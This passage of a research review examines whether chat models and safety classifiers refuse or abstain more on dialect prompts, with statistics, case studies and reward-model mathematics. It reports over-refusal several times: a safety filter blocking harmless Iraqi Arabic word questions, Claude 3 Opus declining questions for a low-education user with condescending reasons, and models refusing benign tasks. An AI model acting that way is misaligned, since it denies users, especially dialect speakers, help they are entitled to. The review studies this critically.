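| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

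Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. After correction for testing eight models, the increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Abstention depended far more on the model than on whether the question had a correct answer.

Differences in the models' knowledge probably explain some of the spread, but they can't easily explain all of it. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra chose a substantive answer more than 98% of the time even when all the substantive answers were wrong. ChatGPT Astra, from the same developer, abstained on most questions that did have a correct answer. The most likely explanation is that developers make different choices about when a model should give a substantive answer. Wilcox and colleagues did not test this, and they caution that their results do not explain the models' policies.

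Tuning can produce differences in how often models abstain. According to Wen and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on examples that say "I don't know" makes models abstain more, sometimes on questions they could have answered. Preference tuning can reduce this excess abstention if the training pairs reward answering what the model knows. It can also increase abstention if the preference judgements favour caution or the reward model puts too much weight on safety.

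Chat models therefore probably do not abstain on unfamiliar input as a general rule. If tuning sets how readily a model abstains, any effect of dialect may differ from model to model, even among models from one developer. Because abstention rates vary so much between models, a raw rate is nearly meaningless as evidence about dialect. If a model abstains on 40% of AAE questions, that could be a severe dialect effect, or the model could abstain that often in any dialect. Distinguishing the two requires the model's abstention rate on the same questions in SAE.

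### Paired prompts and their faults

Paired prompts allow that comparison if the two versions differ only in dialect. Careful matching can make a difference. Itai and colleagues, for example, built pairs from a shared template, such as a question about when "the film *Casino Royale*" came out and the same question about "the 2006 film". Directions computed from these pairs affected abstention more than directions computed from unmatched sets of questions, which could also differ in other ways. Dialect pairs are harder to match because a dialect can change every part of a sentence.

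One common method generates the dialect version by rule. Harvey and colleagues used Multi-VALUE, a tool that inserts grammatical features catalogued by linguists. It inserts obligatory features every time, rare ones 30% of the time, and those in between 60% of the time. But the catalogue lists 76 features for Appalachian English and only 32 for Chicano English. As a result, many of the Chicano prompts were identical to the SAE originals, while some of the Appalachian ones had so many changes that the researchers discarded and regenerated them. A measured difference between the two dialects could therefore partly reflect how many features the catalogue lists for each. The tool also doesn't change vocabulary, so it would never produce a word like *finna* ("about to").

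Translating real dialect into SAE avoids this problem but may change the meaning or tone. Harvey and colleagues examined a widely used set of AAE tweets that crowd workers had translated into SAE. The workers had instructions to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons. Many also removed swear words, against the instructions, and in over 10% of pairs the AAE tweet contained more swearing than the SAE version. This is a serious flaw in a study of refusals, because a model that reacts to profanity would refuse more of the AAE tweets even if their grammar made no difference.

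A third source of dialect text is another language model, which may add stereotypes as well as dialect grammar. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written AAE tended to include stereotyped ideas about how African Americans grow up, although its tone was more positive than that of human-written text. If a model responds differently to this text, the reason could be the content rather than the dialect.

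Even a prompt that researchers check by hand can have this fault. The AAE instruction in *Dialect vs Demographics*, which they drafted with a model's help, begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The SAE control has no greeting or appeal for help and only asks for a one-sentence response. The sentence that the model had to complete stayed in SAE throughout, so the experiment tested one stylised AAE instruction about 2,200 times.

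A study can also collect many responses and still have a small sample. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected 144,402 responses from 19 models in its dialect experiment, all concerning the same 35 pairs of texts. Its main test correctly used the average for each pair, which gave samples of 15 and 20. Repeating a prompt does not make up for having few prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), once Llama 3.1 8B had refused a tweet, it was more likely to refuse the same tweet again.

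The best solution is to have dialect speakers write the requests they would actually send, but this is slow and expensive. It also reduces experimental control, since two people asking for the same thing rarely differ only in dialect.

### Conditional Dialect Group Invariance

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* deals with drift in translation by translating twice. Its corpus, REAL-AAE, started with 17,495 tweets that an earlier project had linked to African American users by location and social network. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE. After removing 16 failures, the researchers had 17,479 sets of three texts: the original tweet, the SAE version and the back-translation. Ten of the failures were tweets that the translator's safety filter had blocked, a tiny share of the corpus but one that researchers studying refusals would particularly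 want to keep.

Three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 of the sets. In 91.3% of cases, all three agreed on whether the translation had preserved the meaning. This figure measures agreement among the speakers, not the share of translations that were accurate.

The measure itself, conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI), uses a task in which a model labels each text as positive, negative or neutral. If *y* stands for the model's label, then

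$$\text{cDGI} = \Pr\left(y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{SAE}} \;\middle|\; y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{back}}\right)$$

The score covers only tweets whose back-translation the native speakers judged to be natural AAE and whose original and back-translation get the same label from the model. It is the share of these tweets whose SAE version also gets that label. A score of 1 means that changing the dialect never changed the label.

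Suppose a model labels ten such tweets as follows:

| Original AAE | SAE version | Back-translated AAE | Number of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Negative | 6 |
| Negative | Neutral | Negative | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | Neutral | 1 |
| Negative | Neutral | Neutral | 1 |

The original and the SAE version have the same label for 7 of the 10 tweets, so simple agreement is 0.70. But in the last two rows the label changed between two AAE versions of the same tweet, which suggests that something other than dialect, such as a shift in meaning, affected the label. Excluding those two leaves eight tweets, six of which kept their label in SAE, so cDGI is 6/8, or 0.75.

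For the six models in the study, cDGI ranged from 0.866 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.525 for Llama 3.1 70B. These scores were only 0.01 to 0.09 higher than simple agreement, so translation drift seems to explain little of the disagreement between AAE and SAE.

A low cDGI can, however, come from inconsistent labelling rather than dialect bias. A model that chose among the three labels at random would score about 0.33 without being sensitive to dialect. In the published results, Llama gave the original, the SAE version and the back-translation the same label for 27.8% of tweets. Dividing this by its cDGI of 0.525 gives a rough estimate of how often its labels for the two AAE versions agreed, about 53%. Its labels for AAE and SAE agreed 47% of the time, only slightly less often. For Gemma, the two AAE versions agreed about 97% of the time, and AAE and SAE 85% of the time. Dialect therefore clearly affected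 Gemma's labels, even though it has the best score, while much of Llama's low score seems to come from inconsistent labelling.

Researchers could apply the same formula to refusals by replacing the three labels with "answered" and "declined". It would work poorly when models rarely decline, because nearly all pairs would have matching labels whatever the effect of dialect. It would also give the same score whether the model declined more in AAE or more in SAE, but the hypothesis depends on which.

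### What six refusals in fifty can show

Suppose a model refuses 6 of 50 dialect prompts, a handful like the refusals that Alseelawi and Aljumaily found for Iraqi Arabic. The observed rate is 12%, but another 50 prompts of the same kind would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. For an observed share *p* of *n* prompts, it is

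$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.12 and *n* = 50, the middle of the interval is 0.147 and it extends 0.091 either way, so it runs from about 6% to 24%. The refusals are therefore probably not a fluke confined to these prompts, but the true rate could be one in eighteen or nearly one in four. The interval assumes that the 50 prompts are independent and typical of the requests in question, which 50 variations on one template would not be.

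The interval also contains no information about SAE, so the researchers need the model's responses to the SAE half of each pair. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals of the same 100 prompts in English and Somali, shows how to analyse paired responses. It uses McNemar's test, which is based only on the pairs where the model refused exactly one version. If the language made no difference, the model would be equally likely to have refused the English or the Somali version in each of these pairs.

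If the model refused none of the 50 SAE versions, it refused only the dialect version in all six differing pairs. The probability of a split this lopsided in either direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, which is fairly good evidence of a difference. If it instead refused two SAE versions, one of them for a request it also refused in dialect, then it refused only the dialect version in five pairs and only the SAE version in one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so a single request refused only in SAE is enough to make the evidence weak.

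A small study that finds no refusals is inconclusive, because zero refusals in 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. A larger sample gives a narrower confidence interval. With 60 refusals in 500 prompts, the observed rate is 12% and the interval is 9% to 15%.

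## Whether models decline dialect prompts more often

The clearest reported case of a system declining dialect requests comes from Iraqi Arabic. Alseelawi and Aljumaily, members of a national team building a language model for Iraq, found it with their Mizan benchmark. They wrote its 340 items from scratch because a translated question tests the translator's wording rather than a dialect speaker's.

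A program can score 190 of the items. These are 50 multiple-choice questions on understanding Iraqi Arabic, 50 on knowledge of Iraq, 50 official letters from which the system must extract details, and 40 multiple-choice questions in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, got every MSA question right but did worse on the Iraqi items than two other Claude models. The records showed that it had returned nothing at all for seven items. Each asks what an everyday word or particle means:

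- *hassa*, "now"
- *khosh*, "good"
- *ya-m'awwad*, a friendly way to address someone
- *da*, a particle that marks an action in progress
- *chan*, a linking verb
- *jahhal*, "children"
- *chaykhana*, a traditional tea house

The same seven items got empty replies in three separate runs, and quadrupling the maximum reply length made no difference. The researchers then sent the items both through an intermediary service and directly to Anthropic. Every response listed the stop reason as "refusal", the category as "cyber" and the output as zero tokens. An attached explanation cited restrictions on "violative cyber content", so Anthropic's system had apparently classified a question about a tea house as a cybersecurity risk.

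These refusals explain the low score. Alseelawi and Aljumaily report that Fable 5 refused 6 of the 50 comprehension questions (12%) and 3.7% of all 190 items, or seven items. The seventh therefore seems to belong to another part of the Iraqi track. Each item on that track is worth two-thirds of a point, so seven correct answers would have raised Fable 5's score from 77.3 to about 82.0, the same as Claude Opus 5's.

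The contrast with MSA is weaker evidence than it looks. Mizan has only 20 MSA comprehension questions, and they are not MSA versions of the Iraqi questions. A paired test would also have asked for the meaning of the MSA words for "now" and "children". If six refusals fell at random among the 70 comprehension questions, all six would be on Iraqi questions about 12% of the time. Fable 5 answered the other 44 Iraqi comprehension questions, nearly all of them correctly, so the dialect alone was not enough to cause a refusal.

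The other 26 systems refused nothing. They ranged from GPT-6 Astra to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that got many of the Iraqi questions wrong. This counts against the claim that chat models generally decline what is unfamiliar, but the multiple-choice format makes refusals less likely, since a model that doesn't know a word can still pick an option. Mizan also has 150 open-ended items, including 50 on safety, where refusals are more likely. Human judges had not yet scored them when the paper appeared.

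### A block by a safety filter

Alseelawi and Aljumaily attribute the seven refusals to safety training that leaves out the dialect, but Anthropic's documents suggest that a separate safety filter caused them.

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample of the response developers receive when Fable 5 declines a request. As in Mizan, the content is empty, the stop reason is "refusal", the category is "cyber" and the output is zero tokens long. The same documentation says the category names the policy area that triggered the classifier. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* states that "classifier blocks are distinct from model refusals", although both carry the same stop reason. A model that declines a request itself would also normally write a sentence saying so, and the responses in Mizan contained no text.

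A filter therefore almost certainly caused the seven refusals, so the hypothesis loses its best example. It is unclear what the refusals show about the chat model, since the filter stopped it from answering.

Such mistakes are unsurprising given the filter's design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that look for harmful cybersecurity requests and outputs during a conversation. Because a classifier will miss some dangerous requests, Anthropic sets it to block any request that doesn't look "very clearly safe", including some that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected it to block many more harmless requests. At the end of June 2026, the company added an improved classifier, which raised the number of false alarms in routine coding and debugging.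 Mizan appeared in September, so the researchers probably tested Fable 5 with that classifier in place.

This suggests an explanation similar to the hypothesis, but for the classifier rather than the chat model. If the classifier's training data included little Iraqi Arabic, the dialect would be out of distribution for it, whatever the chat model had learned, and it might not rate a question about *khosh* as clearly safe. However, Anthropic doesn't publish those data, and the explanation doesn't show why 44 similar questions got through. The filter may also have made odd mistakes in standard English. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* is only a press anecdote, but its example is in very ordinary English.

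Putting the seven questions to Claude Mythos 5 could settle which component was responsible. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, so if it answered them, the filter was the cause. Mizan did not include Mythos 5, which Anthropic has restricted to selected organisations.

The effect on users depends on how they reach the model. When a request is blocked, developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get an empty response unless they have set up an alternative, which is probably why Mizan recorded blanks. In Claude's own apps, the request goes to another model by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* names Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity blocks. An Iraqi who asked about *khosh* in the app would probably get an answer, but the conversation would stay on the less capable model until the user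 switched back.

Anthropic has not announced a fix for dialect. Its help page, which also covers the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, lists a 6 August 2026 update to the biology classifier, the subject of Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but no change concerning dialects. Cybersecurity is not among the categories the page lists as having the lowest false alarm rates as of September 2026. The classifiers still check every request to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, but it is unknown whether 5.2 would still block the seven questions.

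### Refusals that depend on the user or the task

Two other studies found high refusal rates in experiments about language and social background, but in neither does dialect explain most of the refusals.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, preceded by a short biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus declined almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education and limited English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B declined slightly fewer questions with that biography than without one.

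The questions had the same wording for every user, so unfamiliar phrasing can't explain the difference. In one reply, Claude justified itself by calling a question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It had answered the same questions correctly for other users. The finding would be relevant to dialect if a model inferred a similar background from how someone writes, but this experiment did not test that.

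*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* varied dialect by using 2,019 AAE tweets, each paired with an SAE version written by a crowd worker. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated tweets either one at a time or with both versions shown together.

The main finding is that all three models generally rated the AAE versions lower on good traits and higher on bad ones. The gaps mostly widened when the models saw the two versions side by side. In that setting, DeepSeek-V3 gave the SAE tweets an average of 3.31 for articulation and the AAE tweets 1.83. Models that seem only mildly biased when they judge texts separately may therefore be much more biased when they compare people, as they might in hiring.

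When given one tweet at a time, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the SAE ones. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 refused almost none in either variety. Llama's refusals usually cited rules against profiling or judging individuals, a reasonable objection to rating how lazy or stupid a tweet is. The task itself explains most of the refusals, since the rate was nearly as high for SAE.

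The remaining gap of three percentage points is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. With 2,019 tweets in each variety, it is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05) if the two sets are treated as independent samples. The researchers did not report a significance test. Harvey and colleagues found that crowd workers also tend to tone down the swearing when they translate AAE tweets, which could produce a gap of this size even if grammar had no effect. When Llama rated both versions of a tweet together, it refused 11% of the pairs, but each refusal covered both versions, so the refusal rates could not differ between varieties.

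The researchers then trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the scores it had given the SAE version. Refusals fell to 5.46% for AAE and 2.85% for SAE. Since the training taught the model to respond with scores, one would expect both rates to fall sharply. The difference barely changed in percentage points, but the AAE rate was now almost twice the SAE rate. The training may have generalized slightly less well to AAE, or the same differences in content may have persisted.

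### Cases where models declined less often

Two studies report fewer refusals when prompts use a less familiar form of language, whereas the hypothesis predicts more refusals for dialect. The first, *Dialect vs Demographics*, studies dialect itself. According to its abstract, dialect reduces the probability of refusal to "near zero", but the paper's raw counts support a much weaker result.

The unfinished Wikipedia sentences in this experiment concerned gender, race, religion and politics, as in "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". In three conditions, the user stated in SAE that he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no identity and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singlish or SAE. The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B declined, out of 2,201 prompts in each condition. The other model, Qwen3-VL-8B, never declined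 a prompt.

| Instruction | Stated identity | Declined | Share | Explicit policy refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Black | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |
| SAE | White | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| SAE | Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
| AAE | None | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| SAE | None | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| Singlish | None | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |

The biggest difference is between users who stated an identity and those who did not. The study's reported 99.88% reduction in the odds of refusal comes from comparing these two groups. But the group without an identity includes the plain SAE control, so the figure mainly measures the effect of leaving out the biography. Without a biography, the small difference between AAE and SAE could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19, treating the prompts as independent samples).

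Gemma declined Singlish prompts much less often, but this may be due to the wording of one instruction. It usually declined by asking for clarification or the rest of the sentence, and the Singlish instruction to "write one short sentence answer" may have made the task clearer. The published AAE instruction contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which may have made the task less clear. The experiment used only one synthetic instruction for each variety, so it can't separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of the wording.

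The researchers also found that answers to Singlish instructions were slightly more negative in tone than answers to SAE ones. They are concerned that dialect speakers may get less protection from hostile content, which would be a fairness problem even if lower refusal rates were convenient for users. But the prompts were harmless, so the results don't show whether dialect changes how models respond to harmful requests.

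Before it was tuned on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also scored nearly the same for good behaviour in SAE and AAE. The scores don't count refusals separately, but they don't suggest that the model was more guarded in AAE.

The second result is far more lopsided, but it concerns a separate language rather than a dialect. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 sentences to complete in English and in Swahili translation. A typical prompt was an unfinished sentence about a social group, such as "A [group] is known for...". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

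Swahili makes up about 0.01% of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining, while English makes up about 43%. If models declined prompts in language that was rare in their training data, GPT-5.2 should have refused more of the Swahili prompts.

Prompts about race and ethnicity accounted for 104 of the 169 refusals. Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". These figures are more likely to be shares of all refusals, since 30, 20 and 15 out of 169 give the same percentages. If so, GPT-5.2 refused "Black person" in 30 of the 50 sentence templates, or 60%.

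Those refusals may not have been mistakes. Zhang and colleagues regard the templates as neutral, but a sentence that begins with a racial group and "is known for" invites a stereotype. On the race and ethnicity prompts, 39.2% of GPT-5.2's completions contained a stereotype in English, compared with 51.2% in Swahili. Part of that difference may come from prompts that the model refused in English but completed with a stereotype in Swahili.

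The result may not carry over to dialects. Translation into Swahili replaces nearly every word, including the name of the group, while a sentence in AAE would usually still contain the words "Black person". If certain English words triggered the refusals, an AAE prompt would still contain most of them. The Swahili prompts also came from Google Translate, and native speakers found systematic errors in them, including a literal rendering of "mixed-race", so some prompts may not have named the intended group clearly.

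### Wrong answers where a model could have abstained

A model can also fail to decline because it doesn't detect that it has misunderstood. Coggins and colleagues tested this indirectly by asking factual questions without the passages that contained the answers. They translated the questions into AAE and West African Pidgin with automatic tools, and a speaker reviewed the translations. Three models each received the same 100 questions in the original and both translations. The table shows how often each model's answers were wrong.

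| Model | SAE | AAE | West African Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| Grok 2 | 56% | 55% | 69% |

The models got about half the questions wrong even in SAE, so they had many opportunities to answer "I don't know". Some of these errors came from outdated reference answers, but many other questions were hard to answer without the passage. Yet the models rarely responded that they didn't understand, even in Pidgin, where they made the most mistakes.

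The increase in errors for Pidgin is less certain than the published p-values suggest. Coggins and colleagues treated each model's SAE error rate as exact and tested only for an increase. A two-sided test that allows for uncertainty in both rates raises p from 0.007 to about 0.06 for Grok and from 0.032 to about 0.15 for GPT-4o mini. All three models still made more errors in Pidgin than in SAE, while AAE made almost no difference.

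The study is poor evidence about how often models abstain, because the researchers did not count abstentions. They also told the models to answer in fewer than 20 words, which may have discouraged clarifying questions. The study does show that a model can have difficulty with a dialect without responding more hesitantly, as was also true of Amazon's Rufus with AAE.

### Why unfamiliar input can push refusal either way

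The hypothesis can predict either more or fewer refusals, which helps to explain these mixed results. It holds that behaviour learned in tuning depends on whether a request resembles the tuning data. Models learn to refuse largely through tuning, so if what they learn there weakens as requests become less familiar, they should decline *fewer* dialect requests. The hypothesis predicts more refusals only if tuning also teaches models to decline when they can't tell what a request is.

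Both effects could occur, even in the same system. Suppose that a system estimates how risky a request is and declines when the estimate exceeds a threshold. In a familiar form, it can read the signs of risk or harmlessness clearly. In an unfamiliar form it misses some of them, so its estimate moves towards whatever it assumes by default:

$$r_{\text{dialect}} = \lambda\, r_{\text{standard}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{default}}$$

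Here *r* is the estimated risk, and λ is the share of the usual evidence that the system still picks up when a prompt is in dialect. If the system reads the dialect perfectly, λ is 1 and the estimate is the same as for the standard version. The table uses invented numbers, with λ at 0.5 and a default risk of 0.20.

| Request | Risk, standard form | Risk, dialect | Cautious system (declines above 0.10) | Tolerant system (declines above 0.50) |
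|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a common word | 0.02 | 0.11 | Declines only the dialect version | Answers both |
| A sentence about a racial group to complete | 0.70 | 0.45 | Declines both | Declines only the standard version |

The same loss of information makes the cautious system decline a harmless question and the tolerant system answer a request it would otherwise have declined. Fable 5's filter, with its wide safety margin, resembles the cautious system, and GPT-5.2's responses to the Swahili prompts resemble those of the tolerant one.

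This is only a sketch, and two cases chosen after the fact can't confirm it, but researchers could test it. If it is right, then when requests are written in an unfamiliar dialect, very cautious systems should be more likely to refuse plainly harmless ones, and tolerant systems should be less likely to refuse ones that merely look sensitive. Researchers would need to report the two kinds of request separately, because the effects could cancel out in a combined total. They would also need to check whether a filter or the model itself had declined.

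For AAE, λ may be close to 1. Chat models recognise the variety easily and seem to interpret most of it correctly, so they should detect most of the signs of risk that they detect in SAE. The measured differences are small, at 0.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and about 3 for Llama 3.1 8B, but wording or content also differed in those experiments. Reliably detecting a true difference as small as Gemma's would take roughly 10,000 prompts in each variety, or fewer with a paired analysis.

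## How reward models treat dialect

The differences in refusal rates are small and inconsistent, so they leave open whether preference tuning rewards a chat model for declining requests in dialect. In RLHF, that reward would have to come from the reward model, whose scores are used to train the chat model. Researchers have tested 27 open reward models on AAE, but few of their tests measure the kind of bias that the hypothesis depends on.

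### How judgments become scores

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's final hidden state into a single number, then train the result on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* is the answer the judge chose, *y_r* is the answer the judge rejected, and *r* is the score. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a judge would choose *y_c*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options.

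If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

The loss is averaged over all preference pairs, so dialect prompts affect it only in proportion to their number. The corrected estimate for OLMo-2-7B's preference data is about 2 dialect prompts in every 1,000 pairs. At that rate, a reward model that could only guess on those two would have a loss of 0.69 on them instead of, say, 0.31, but its average loss would rise by less than 0.001. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to get dialect prompts right, although the model may still get them right by applying what it learned from SAE.

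The loss also depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, shows that, as a result, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences the reward model predicts nor the chat model that would be best according to it. A reward model could score every answer to an AAE request three points lower than the same answer to the SAE version, and in theory the chat model would learn nothing from that. Dialect can affect refusals only if it changes the gap between the scores for declining and answering.

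### How scores train the chat model

In the reinforcement learning stage, the chat model writes answers to a set of training prompts and the reward model scores them. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

*D* is the set of training prompts and π is the chat model, which gives each possible answer *y* a probability. The first term is the average score of the chat model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the model at the start of this stage. *D_KL* measures how far the chat model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the chat model could start producing strange text that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

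Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution. The best chat model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing a reply that declines with one that answers gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{decline}} \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\text{answer}} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{decline}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{answer}} \mid x)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y_{\text{decline}}) - r(x, y_{\text{answer}})}{\beta}\right)$$

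Suppose the starting model treats a request the same way in both varieties, but the reward model's score for declining, minus its score for answering, is one point higher when the request is in AAE. With β at 0.5, the tuned model's odds of declining would be e² (about 7.4) times as high in AAE. If it declined 1% of the SAE requests, it would decline about 7% of the AAE ones. A fairly small bias in the reward model could therefore have a large effect.

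But this solution assumes perfect training on every prompt, whereas real training averages both terms of the objective over only the prompts in *D*. If *D* contains no requests in dialect, the objective doesn't reward good replies to them, and the penalty doesn't directly stop the model from drifting on them. How the chat model responds to a dialect request then depends on how it generalises from SAE.

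Developers may also use different prompts for the two stages. According to the textbook, OpenAI's early chat model InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Dialect could be missing from either set or both. The mathematics is consistent with the hypothesis, but it doesn't predict that a model will decline unfamiliar requests rather than treat them like requests in SAE.

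### Dialect in answers and dialect in prompts

A reward model could be biased against dialect in answers, in prompts or in both. If it gives low scores to answers written in AAE, the chat model will learn to reply in SAE. That may matter to users, but it doesn't train the chat model to decline. The hypothesis is true only if the user's dialect raises the score for declining relative to answering, even when both replies are in SAE.

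One early experiment changed prompts and answers separately. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, used a small reward model that had to pick the better of two summaries. In English it was right 72.3% of the time. The researchers then translated parts of the material into French, Spanish and German:

| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy |
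|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Unfamiliar prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2 points, and unfamiliar answers lowered it by more than 6. Even random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers had expected. The test used one small, old model to judge summaries, and it is often possible to tell a clumsy summary from a good one without reading the original. Still, when a study puts both prompts and answers into dialect, most of the effect may come from the answers.

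Reward models can also be very sensitive to statements about a speaker's identity. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) added short statements to the start of otherwise identical answers. One reward model, trained on legal advice from Reddit, preferred an answer beginning "I am black" to the same answer without the statement 99% of the time, and to one beginning "I am white" 79% of the time. The preference here favoured Black speakers, but the statements were in the answers, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to a Black user's question.

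### Seventeen reward models in two dialects

The main study of dialect in reward models, by Mire and colleagues, used RewardBench, a benchmark in which every prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model gets an item right if it gives the chosen answer the higher score. The researchers removed items containing computer code, which left 1,843, and converted each prompt and both its answers into AAE with two rule-based tools. One tool changed the grammar, and the other respelled words to reflect pronunciation.

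All 17 reward models were less accurate in AAE than in SAE. Average accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, from 78% to 74%, a net loss of about 74 of the 1,843 pairs. The loss is net because a model may also get some pairs right in AAE that it got wrong in SAE. The falls ranged from 1 point (about 18 pairs) to 7 points (about 129 pairs) and were statistically significant for 12 of the models.

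One of the pairs that changed is the phone-PIN example, in which one reward model scored the refusal above "1234" in SAE but below it in AAE. The prompt lost only *is* and a possessive *'s*, but the refusal changed a great deal and now included the phrase "should only be known to deh owner of deh device". The answer "1234" was the same in both versions. A reward model that penalized odd spelling in answers would therefore have switched its choice even if the prompt had no effect on its scores.

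Mire and colleagues print eight cases like this one. In four of them, the prompt is identical in both versions, so the change in ranking must come from the answers. In one of these four, the task is to divide 45 by 9. A reward model scored "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5" above "22.5". When the correct answer was translated to "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", the model scored it below "22.5", which had no words to translate.

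Among the eight cases, three switched towards a refusal and three away from one. These are selected examples, so the equal numbers don't show how often each happens. But they suggest that the test itself could produce both kinds of switch, because translation alters more words in a long answer than in a short one. One reward model switched to "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" from a longer, more sympathetic reply about putting down a sick dog, whose translation contained the non-word "ufenize". In ordinary use the chat model would probably write both replies in SAE, so neither would contain words altered by translation.

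Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of AAE in preference data may partly explain the fall in accuracy. That is plausible, but they did not compare AAE with an equal amount of random misspelling, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from dialect and how much from damaged text. They also had to assume that a judge who preferred one answer in SAE would still prefer it after translation into AAE.

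The type of reward model seems to make little difference. Five of the 17 are chat models tuned with DPO, which can double as reward models by scoring an answer on how much more likely it became during tuning. In Mire and colleagues' results, these five lost 3.8 points on average and the others lost 4.0. Other research gives reason to expect the DPO models to do worse. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that this type did consistently worse than separate reward models on new kinds of prompts and answers, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found it less robust to changes of wording.

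### Translated dialect and real dialect

Mire and colleagues also tested directly whether reward models give lower scores to answers in AAE, by comparing the scores for the SAE and AAE versions of the same text. On the translated RewardBench answers, all 17 models favoured SAE, by a large average margin of 0.68 standard deviations.

They repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Most pairs were an AAE tweet and its SAE version, and the rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. The preference for SAE mostly vanished. The table shows six of the models. Positive numbers mean a preference for SAE, and negative numbers mean a preference for AAE.

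| Reward model | Translated by rule | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 0.48 | −0.49 |
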